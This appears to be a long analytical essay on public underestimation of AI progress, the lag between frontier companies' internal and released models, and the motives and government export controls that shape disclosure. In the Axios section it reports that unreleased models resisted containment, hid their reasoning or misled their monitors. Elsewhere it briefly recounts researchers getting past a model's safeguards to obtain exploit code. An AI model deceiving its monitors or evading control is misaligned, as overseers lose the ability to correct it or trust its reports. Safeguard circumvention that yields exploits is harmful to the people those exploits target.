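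The barrier is mostly money. OpenAI sells extra credits to subscribers and direct access to its models to developers, so an outsider with a large budget could run the 20 attempts too. But few people would spend hundreds of dollars to check whether their opinion of AI is out of date.

### Growth that compounds

People who judge today's AI accurately can still misjudge next year's if they extrapolate the trend badly. Psychologists have known for half a century that people extrapolate badly when something grows by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants exponentially growing series as numbers and graphs and asked them to continue the series. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Neither special instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience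 with things that grow helped.

Many people misjudge compound growth even when they have a financial incentive to get it right. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about it. About a third answered as if growth didn't compound.

Suppose the longest task an AI model can reliably finish has risen from one and a half hours to three in the past eight months. Someone who expects linear growth adds another hour and a half every eight months and predicts seven and a half hours in two years' time. Someone who expects the doubling to continue predicts 24 hours. For four years' time, their forecasts are 12 hours and 192 hours, a 16-fold difference, although both people started from the same facts.

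But straight-line thinking can't fully explain low forecasts about AI, because the slowdown that the public predicted in the LEAP survey was too sharp. Continuing the public's forecast for 2026 in a straight line would bring the record on METR's software benchmark to eight hours in early 2029, eight years before the public's median date. The experts' date was also later than a straight line from their own 2026 forecast would give. People who expect so sharp a slowdown are expressing a belief about AI itself, and that belief isn't foolish, because every exponential trend eventually stops.

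People who work with AI every day also expect it to slow down. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI multiplied the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. They reported a rise of 0.7 over the first year and expected a rise of 0.5 over the next.

### Launches in the news

People who don't follow the benchmarks depend on journalists to tell them about the trend in scores, but a trend is harder to report than a launch, which has a date, a name and a press release. If a score rises by 15% with each of five launches, it about doubles, but each gain would look small, and a reader who missed two or three launches couldn't reconstruct the trend.

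The evidence for this theory is thin. Lovely noted that around the time OpenAI announced o3, headlines in the Wall Street Journal, WIRED and the New York Times suggested that AI was slowing down. He also complained that sceptics "triumphantly" amplify chatbots' obvious mistakes. These examples fit the theory badly, since much of the press ignored o3 even though it was a launch, and the headlines Lovely objected to were about a trend, which they got wrong. Coverage may well matter a great deal, but one writer's impression of a few weeks of it can't establish how much.

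### When close use inflates the estimate

The causes described so far all lead people to underestimate AI. METR's experiments with programmers are the main reason to hesitate before relying on the people who use AI most to correct this. Asking them would be the best correction if underestimation were the only error.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks on mature software projects that they had known for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

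The slowdown result is now dated. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed, and they worked on code they knew unusually well. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the finding was plausible for those tasks and tools, but that readers were likely to overgeneralize it. The participant also conceded that the results were a reason to be less confident in the feeling of being faster now. METR (2025) thought the more robust lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

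METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% decrease in time to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase for the new ones.

The more revealing result was that the experiment was becoming unreliable because developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, which are the tasks that would have shown a large speedup. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment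 harder too. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how large.

That leaves researchers relying more on what users report, and METR's survey of 349 technical workers shows why this is a problem. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked about the value of the work, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be sincere. For example, a researcher may report an enormous speedup after using AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but might never have bothered to build it without AI.

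METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have judged their gains more accurately, or they may have overcorrected. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI were probably more likely to answer.

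These results cast doubt on the large time savings that employees reported in Anthropic's survey, because METR found this kind of self-report unreliable. But a developer can be wrong about time saved without being wrong about what a model can do. Someone whose estimate of the time saved is off by 40 percentage points may still know that the agent completed the job.

### What full disclosure would leave in place

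If AI companies published every test score, the cost of every impressive result and the exact model behind every answer, the clear labels would help people who think there is only one ChatGPT. But labels wouldn't improve the model those people use, and OpenAI's experience with the router suggests that many wouldn't want a better model if it were slower.

The router chose the stronger model automatically, so users didn't need to know when to select it. Yet according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI withdrew it from free users and those on the cheapest plan after four months. A source told WIRED that daily use had suffered because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Those answers also cost more to produce. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat. Secrecy played no part under either explanation, and the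 free tier would probably be much the same if OpenAI were completely open.

Progress would also remain uneven if companies disclosed more, because the unevenness comes from how they train models and what people ask of them. Publishing a model's mathematics score wouldn't improve its dinner recipes. If Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants are any guide, people would still expect growth to follow a straight line, although a chart of the calculated growth might help those who trust it. Journalists would have more material for stories about trends, but they might not write them.

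Disclosure could do more to help people account for computing power. If a company said that a result took 20 attempts and thousands of dollars, readers would understand why their own chatbot couldn't match it. Companies could also temper enthusiasts' views by publishing comparisons of how long their employees think tasks took and how long they actually took. Few outsiders have records good enough to make these comparisons.

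Users' misjudgments are therefore weak evidence that companies are hiding anything, since most would occur even if companies had no secrets. But customers cannot learn how good unreleased models are by using a chatbot, however much money, patience or skill they have.

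## The gap between models inside companies and models on sale

Until late 2026, AI companies published very little about models they hadn't released. Outsiders knew when a model went on sale but usually not when the company's own staff started using it. In early November, METR published dated scores for several of Anthropic's internal models, and by 4 December both OpenAI and Anthropic had published measurements of models that outsiders can't buy. There are only a few figures, and the companies chose which to share, but they allow a rough estimate of how far the models on sale lag behind the internal ones.

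### How long the public waits

The table below lists release lags for models with at least one known internal date. A date is official if the company gave it or METR took it from the company's data. A date is inferred if it rests on other evidence. Some rows give a score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

| Model | Inside the company | Public got it, or an equal | Lag |
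|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training (official) | 14 March 2023 (official) | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By 19 July 2025 (official; date of staff access unknown) | By late November 2025, another company's model (inferred) | Roughly 4 months, in mathematics only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late February 2026 (official) | 7 April 2026, selected organisations only (official); June 2026, Fable 5 (month official, equality inferred) | About 6 weeks for selected organisations, 3 to 4 months for the public |
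| Anthropic's August model (AECI 175.8) | August 2026 (official) | September 2026, Opus 5.5 at 177.4 (month official, equality inferred) | Roughly 1 month |
| Anthropic's September model (181.8) | September 2026 (official) | None by 5 December | More than 2 months so far |
| Anthropic's November model (186.3) | November 2026 (official) | None by 5 December | Up to 5 weeks so far |
| OpenAI's November model | By 22 November 2026 (official) | None by 5 December | About 2 weeks or more so far |

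The date for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI's system card. Employees may have got the model a little after training ended, so the gap was probably slightly shorter than seven months. Some of the public also used GPT-4 before they knew it existed. On launch day, Microsoft revealed that the preview of its new Bing chatbot had been running an early version for five weeks.

OpenAI described its olympiad model as experimental and didn't say when most staff could use it, so the row uses a substitute. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone can download. Like OpenAI's model, it solved five of the six problems on the exam. The problems had been public for four months by then, so the comparison slightly favors DeepSeek.

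A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and its release as separate events. According to Brinton's post of 24 November 2026, *If it's not safe for the public*, METR's chart of internal models uses "the date most Anthropic employees could use them".

Fable 5 was probably the first model as good as Mythos Preview that any customer could use. The two have the same pretraining score in Anthropic's data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account, describes the data in detail. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5, from the same month as Fable 5, generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on 38 hard software tasks. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from 12 June to 1 July, so customers who missed the first few days waited about four months in all.

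A public model counts as "equal" to one of the unnamed Anthropic models if its AECI score is at least as high. Opus 5.5 passed the August model within weeks, but no public Claude model has reached the September model's score. The months come from a chart by Anthropic, which may not define staff access the way METR does.

Some delay is hard to avoid. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before publishing its assessment on 1 September. A company that wants outsiders to test a finished model before release therefore needs a couple of weeks for the testing alone.

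### How to measure a capability gap

To measure how much more capable an internal model is than a public one, someone has to give both the same tests, because release lags only measure how long people wait. A single benchmark is a poor choice because it may be too easy or too hard to show the difference.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research group Epoch AI, deals with this problem through item response theory, a statistical method that can compare students who sat different exams. It puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so analysts can estimate a model's score even if it has taken only some of the tests. In a common version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

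1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once.

Suppose s is 0.1 and a public model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. That model should score 50%, and an internal model 7 points more capable should score 67%. On a benchmark 40 points easier, the public model would score 98.2% and the internal one 99.1%. The capability gap is the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the easy benchmark would think the models were almost equally capable.

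AECI scores don't match Epoch's because Anthropic adds its own benchmarks to the public ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives the scores of Anthropic's three unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also confirmed that the November model is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally. It scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

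It is debatable how much a one-point difference on the index means. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It also argues that benchmarks depend partly on the models, since designers write new tests in response to what current models can do. Scores also depend on the choice of tests and weights. A commenter replying to Seth Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noticed that the system card for Mythos 5.2 lists a score of 177.1, about 2.3 points below Kaplan's figure for Fable 5.2, and suggested that Anthropic had used slightly different weights. Changing the weights would tend to move internal and public scores together, so it should affect the gap less than it affects either score.

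OpenAI's gap is harder to measure, because the company has published only the pretraining loss of its November model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. On text from OpenAI's own code base, the November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model.

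Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the difference between the two models is about ten weeks of pretraining progress.

Those ten weeks may correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in ability, because pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on AECI and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

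### Brinton's estimate in months

Brinton used the scores in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to calculate the average daily lead of the best internal score over the best public one. The period ran from late February, when most staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got a model METR calls Model 4. The average lead was about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Fable was unavailable. Another variant of the calculation gave 4.5.

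The gap moves up and down, widening when staff get a new model and shrinking when the public gets one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that two of the internal models in METR's chart were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates. Kaplan's figures show the same pattern in the autumn. With the September model inside the company and Opus 5.5 on sale, the gap was 4.4 points. Fable 5.2 cut it to 2.4 in early November, and the next internal model took it to 6.9. (If staff got that model before Fable 5.2 came out, the gap briefly reached 8.9.)

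Dividing a gap in scores by the rate at which scores are rising gives the gap in months of progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates of that rate, which were 15.5 points a year before the recent acceleration and 28.8 after it. dprkay's reading of METR's later chart is almost the same as the second estimate, at 29 points a year.

| Gap | At the recent pace (29 points a year) | At the old pace (15.5 points a year) |
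|---|---|---|
| 1.65 points, dprkay's two cases | 3 weeks | 1.3 months |
| 5 points, Brinton's average | 2.1 months | 3.9 months |
| 6.9 points, Kaplan's figures for November | 2.9 months | 5.3 months |

On average, the public's models were about two months of recent progress behind those available to Anthropic's staff. This gap is smaller than the wait for Mythos Preview might suggest, partly because the public got other improved models in the meantime.

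Converting points into months assumes that scores rise in a straight line and that a point means the same at 170 as at 185. It also depends on the slope, which is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the old slope is multiplied by that range, 5 points equal between 1.4 and 2.6 months.

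Brinton's choice of period probably raised the average, since it starts with Mythos Preview, an unusually large jump. But METR's chart may omit better models that only a few researchers could use, which would make the true gap larger. The result also covers only one company over seven months.

The last column of the table matters because people judge how quickly AI improves from past experience. Suppose the public gets each model four months after the company's staff do. At the old pace, the staff are four months of progress ahead. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores now rise 1.9 times as fast, so the same lag equals 4 × 1.9 = 7.6 months of progress at the old pace. In AECI points, the gap grows from about 5 to almost 10. To keep the gap at about 5 points, the company would have to cut the lag to about nine weeks.

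Even the direction of this effect depends on whether the acceleration is real. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, which would turn four months into 5.6. Different choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, or 4.4 to 11.6 months. All of these exceed four months, but at the low end the difference would be too small to notice.

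### What employees told Axios

Axios published its report on unreleased models on the same day as Brinton's post. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be safely released. The sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones and said they had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them.

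Employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There has also been debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the release lag permanent. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, although selling fewer models would presumably cost the companies money.

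An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the companies have much stronger models than they sell.

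The article draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story about confidential work, and it cites some public evidence. The mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. But Mills gives no test scores to show how large the gap is, and no dates for when staff got the models. The article doesn't identify which models failed which containment tests, or how often. It also doesn't give a number for "many employees", so readers can't tell whether a tenth of the workforce is worried or most of it.

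Kaplan's figures, published ten days later, help with the first of these omissions. A lead of 6.9 points is large by the standards of recent releases, but it equals roughly three months of progress at the current pace. Another commenter on Lifland's post pointed out that the new score was about on the trend since Opus 5. Employees may still be right that the model is too dangerous to sell, because a model can cross a threshold in hacking or biology while improving no faster than usual, and AECI doesn't measure how well anyone can control it. Some of the sources may also have been referring to models too new or too restricted to appear in Kaplan's chart.

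### Patel's forecast of a widening gap

Patel gives three reasons for expecting both the lag and the gap to grow. The first is that releasing a model slows work on the next one. A company has to build interfaces and filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing PowerPoint slides.

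Companies may also use their best models only internally to avoid a public backlash. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish. Once each release threatens another group of workers, companies may fear a strong reaction from voters or the government.

Finally, Patel argues that sales will matter less to the companies than research, because whoever builds superintelligence first will earn far more than anyone can from today's products. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes his figures, which come from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth between January and June. The fund estimates that training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude take up over 70% of Anthropic's computing power.

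These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A company that cared only about future sales would also spend heavily on training to make its next product. The internal share can also rise without customers getting less. If customers' use stays at 90 units while internal use grows from 10 to 45, the internal share rises from a tenth to a third. The figures are also an investor's estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power, which should make such claims easier to check.

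So far, release lags don't show the trend Patel predicts. The public waited about seven months for GPT-4, three to four months for a model as good as Mythos Preview, and perhaps one month for a model as good as Anthropic's August model. The September model has already taken longer than the August one did, but these few cases from two companies are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Patel's forecast is also about what happens as AI takes over more of AI research, which may have only just begun.

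Revenue is the most obvious incentive for companies to release their models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Todd notes that more revenue means more money for computing power, so sales pay for the research that Patel thinks will displace them. Customers also have reason to want better models than they can buy now. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

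Investors could weaken this force by providing money that doesn't depend on current sales. Anthropic's stock market listing in November may already have done so, though shareholders presumably expect sales too.

Competition pushes companies to release good models, but not necessarily their best ones. In Anthropic's data, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 3 points (179.4 to 176.4). The true lead may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones. Anthropic can keep a lead of that size while withholding a model that scores 6.9 points higher. If OpenAI released its November model, Anthropic would have a strong reason to respond. But if both companies withhold their best models, neither loses customers to the other, and competition does little to close the gap between their internal and public models.

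Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are harder to hold back because many developers make them. They trail the best closed models by four to eight months, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's November model is about three months of progress ahead of the best public one. If open developers keep up their pace, they should therefore match the November model in roughly seven to eleven months, even if Anthropic never releases it.

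That limit is well above the lags in the table, so Patel could be right. The limit also may not hold, because some open developers improve their models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and they can't distill a model that its owner never lets them use.

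## Why a company may say little about what its models can do

Whether to sell a model and whether to disclose information about it are separate decisions. Kaplan published scores for three models that nobody outside Anthropic can buy. In 2023, OpenAI sold GPT-4 to the public but refused to explain how it had made the model.

Companies have at least five possible reasons to say little, and the evidence for them varies a lot. In the table, a motive is "documented" if a company has given it as its own reason, "reported" if insiders have described it to journalists, and "inferred" if someone has worked it out from the company's incentives.

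| Motive | What a company might hold back | From whom | Evidence that AI companies act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Training methods, research papers, models' reasoning | Rivals | Documented |
| Government reaction | Signs that a model is dangerous enough to restrict | Officials | Inferred, although officials have restricted models |
| Public reaction | Findings about jobs, and how much work AI does inside the company | Voters, workers and customers | Reported, but the company disputes it |
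| Liability | Written findings of danger | Courts and people who might sue | Inferred |
| Misuse and theft | Unrepaired software flaws, ways around safeguards, model weights | Attackers | Documented |

The two documented motives, fear of rivals and fear of hackers, are mainly reasons to keep methods and technical details secret. A company with these fears can usually still publish a test score without much harm. Fear of officials, voters or courts could lead a company to hide the score itself, but the evidence for those motives is much weaker.

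### Competition

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used to build it, the training data and the training method. The company cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more for the time being.

OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on many exams and benchmarks in the same report, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored in the top 10%. Competition therefore explains why outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had built GPT-4, but it can't explain why anyone underestimated the model, since the scores were public.

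Results can still help rivals, mainly by showing that something is possible. Suppose a laboratory thinks a new training method has a 20% chance of working. Trying it would cost $50 million, and success would be worth $200 million. The expected return is $40 million, which is less than the cost, so the laboratory doesn't try. Then a competitor announces that a similar method works, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 80%. The expected return is now $160 million, so the laboratory goes ahead, even though the competitor revealed nothing about how to do it.

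OpenAI may have helped a competitor when it announced o1 in September 2024. It published charts showing that the model's accuracy rose as it spent more computing power on reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar quality. Outsiders can't tell how much the announcement helped DeepSeek, because it may already have been working on the idea.

Charnock and colleagues list other facts that would interest a rival, such as a new pre-training run that is months from release, or how a company divides its computing power. They also worry that if a company disclosed a large shift towards internal research, its competitors would do the same. They propose that companies publish summaries, delay the more sensitive facts a little and give the rest to regulators in private. Delayed disclosure harms the company less because old news is less useful to a rival, but it is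 also less useful to voters if the company makes its important decisions in the meantime.

Google DeepMind has applied a delay of this kind to its own research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company was holding back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months and that researchers had to convince more colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they couldn't imagine DeepMind now publishing Google's 2017 transformer paper, which introduced the design behind most current chatbots. The company said its teams could still publish under the new policies.

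One employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. If that's right, the secrecy made Google's AI look better than it was. Companies have reasons to hide their models' weaknesses as well as their strengths, although people who argue that secrecy keeps the public ignorant of AI progress usually assume that companies are hiding strengths.

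Companies also hide what their models write while thinking. OpenAI showed users of o1 only a summary of its reasoning. Its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. OpenAI wanted to check the model's unfiltered reasoning for signs of manipulation without showing it to customers.

The competitive reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A rival's model can learn more from a full record of the reasoning than from the answer alone, because the record shows how to reach the answer. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how much distillation can help. DeepSeek trained one mid-sized model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding success, and another of the same size on solutions written by R1. The first scored 47% on an American mathematics competition, and the second scored 72.6%. OpenAI published o1's scores, which did not give rivals this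 advantage.

A more drastic step is to weaken the product itself. According to *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post whose author calls it low-confidence, Anthropic limited Fable 5's machine learning abilities so that competitors couldn't use it to speed up their research. The post adds that Anthropic later switched to less controversial methods. Patel thinks it might be sensible for released models to refuse frontier AI research, to deny that help to America's adversaries. A customer who tested such a model would underestimate how much the unrestricted version could help with AI research.

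Fear of rivals hasn't stopped the leading companies from publishing results. From Kaplan's index scores and Pachocki's loss figures, a competitor can learn that progress continues but very little about how to match it. The companies may have withheld more revealing figures.

### The export controls of June and July 2026

The case for keeping quiet around governments rests mostly on one episode. Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the president ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had asked for contract terms that would keep its AI out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

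In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, said it was too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how that group grew from 12 launch partners to about 50, all in the US. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Later the company told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

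On 2 June the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models and explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

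Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

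At 1pm on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company argued that the problem was minor. At 5:21pm it received an "is-informed letter", which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as an order to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of the models. The requirement covered every foreign national, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so by about 10pm it had switched off both models for everyone. Its weaker models stayed available.

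Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier and wider access to its strongest models and to notify it quickly of serious ways around their safeguards.

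The government intervened at OpenAI while its intervention at Anthropic was still under way. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to partners that the government approved. The government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been previewing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but hadn't expected a limit of about 20 partners or government approval of each customer. The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the public got the model on 9 July.

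### Whether disclosure triggered the restrictions

The government's reasons are hard to establish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials hadn't published the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

The immediate trigger was a disclosure, but it came privately from Amazon and concerned a hole in the safeguards. That hole can't fully explain why officials acted only against Fable and Mythos. When Anthropic repeated the test, all eight of the other models it tried, including one from a Chinese company, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders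 ask.

One explanation is that the government believed Anthropic's warnings. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, compared the company to a firm that calls its product a munition in every press release. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he wrote. The forum post on Fable 5 gives a more sympathetic version, in which the government punished Anthropic for trying to warn it.

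The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing in *Fable 6 the return of the king* that the White House ignored everything Anthropic said until the company produced Mythos. He points to the CIA's director, who said it wasn't misplaced to call frontier AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons", and doubts that such people are just repeating a company's slogans. The government's response to GPT-5.6 fits this explanation well, because a source told Axios that officials stepped in over the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

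GPT-5.5 fits this explanation less well. The forum post cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 solved 71% of expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos solved 69%, a difference within the margin of error. Yet nobody restricted GPT-5.5, and an administration official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set. Perhaps officials knew of abilities that these tests missed. If they didn't, Mythos's reputation must have mattered as well as its performance, and Anthropic had done a lot to create that reputation.

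Officials also worried about who could use the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes of the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when the Commerce secretary withdrew the controls, his letter referred to "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that goods reach people who aren't supposed to have them. The administration's existing feud with the company may also have contributed to the order.

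Anthropic's public warnings probably contributed to the order, but they weren't enough to cause it. The company had been giving them since April, yet the government let Fable's launch go ahead in June. The new factor between 9 and 12 June was the calls from Amazon and others.

### What other companies could learn from it

Officials restricted OpenAI's model after seeing its abilities for themselves. The obvious lesson for companies is to stop describing their models as dangerous, but that would not have prevented this restriction, and it would leave the public less informed. To avoid such a restriction, a company would also have to hide its models' abilities from the government, and it would risk a much angrier reaction when officials found out.

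If only models at Mythos's level attract attention, a company also gains by reporting a lower hacking score. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic released a weaker model, Sonnet 5, apparently without asking anyone, and that nobody suggested this was wrong. That companies would under-report is an inference from their incentives, and OpenAI's behaviour counts against it. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on the day the restrictions began, that its model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text.

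The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. It may well have, but according to the source in Axios, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic took its models offline.

Both companies now tell the government more, and sooner, but this doesn't necessarily help the public, because the government has also been secretive. The administration reportedly finalised its testing framework in early August, but Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it still hadn't released the framework by 13 October. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who was about to join OpenAI, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what approval required.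 A company that doesn't know what approval requires can't tell which disclosure will cause trouble, so saying less is the cautious choice.

A company could also keep its best models to itself. *Fables* cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who expects the new regime to widen the gap between internal and public models because it restricts releases but not development. The direct effect was small in the summer of 2026, since OpenAI's restricted preview lasted 13 days and Fable was offline for 19. Keeping a model internal may not offer much protection, because the June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order could disrupt work on a model that its developer never planned to sell.

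### Fear of a public backlash

Patel predicts that companies will hide their best models to avoid a backlash over jobs, but he cites no document in which a company says it will do this. Charnock and colleagues identify a similar problem that already exists. A company that admits its models work for long stretches with little human oversight could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. They suggest publishing only general summaries of such work, but concede that this may not remove the risk to a company's reputation.

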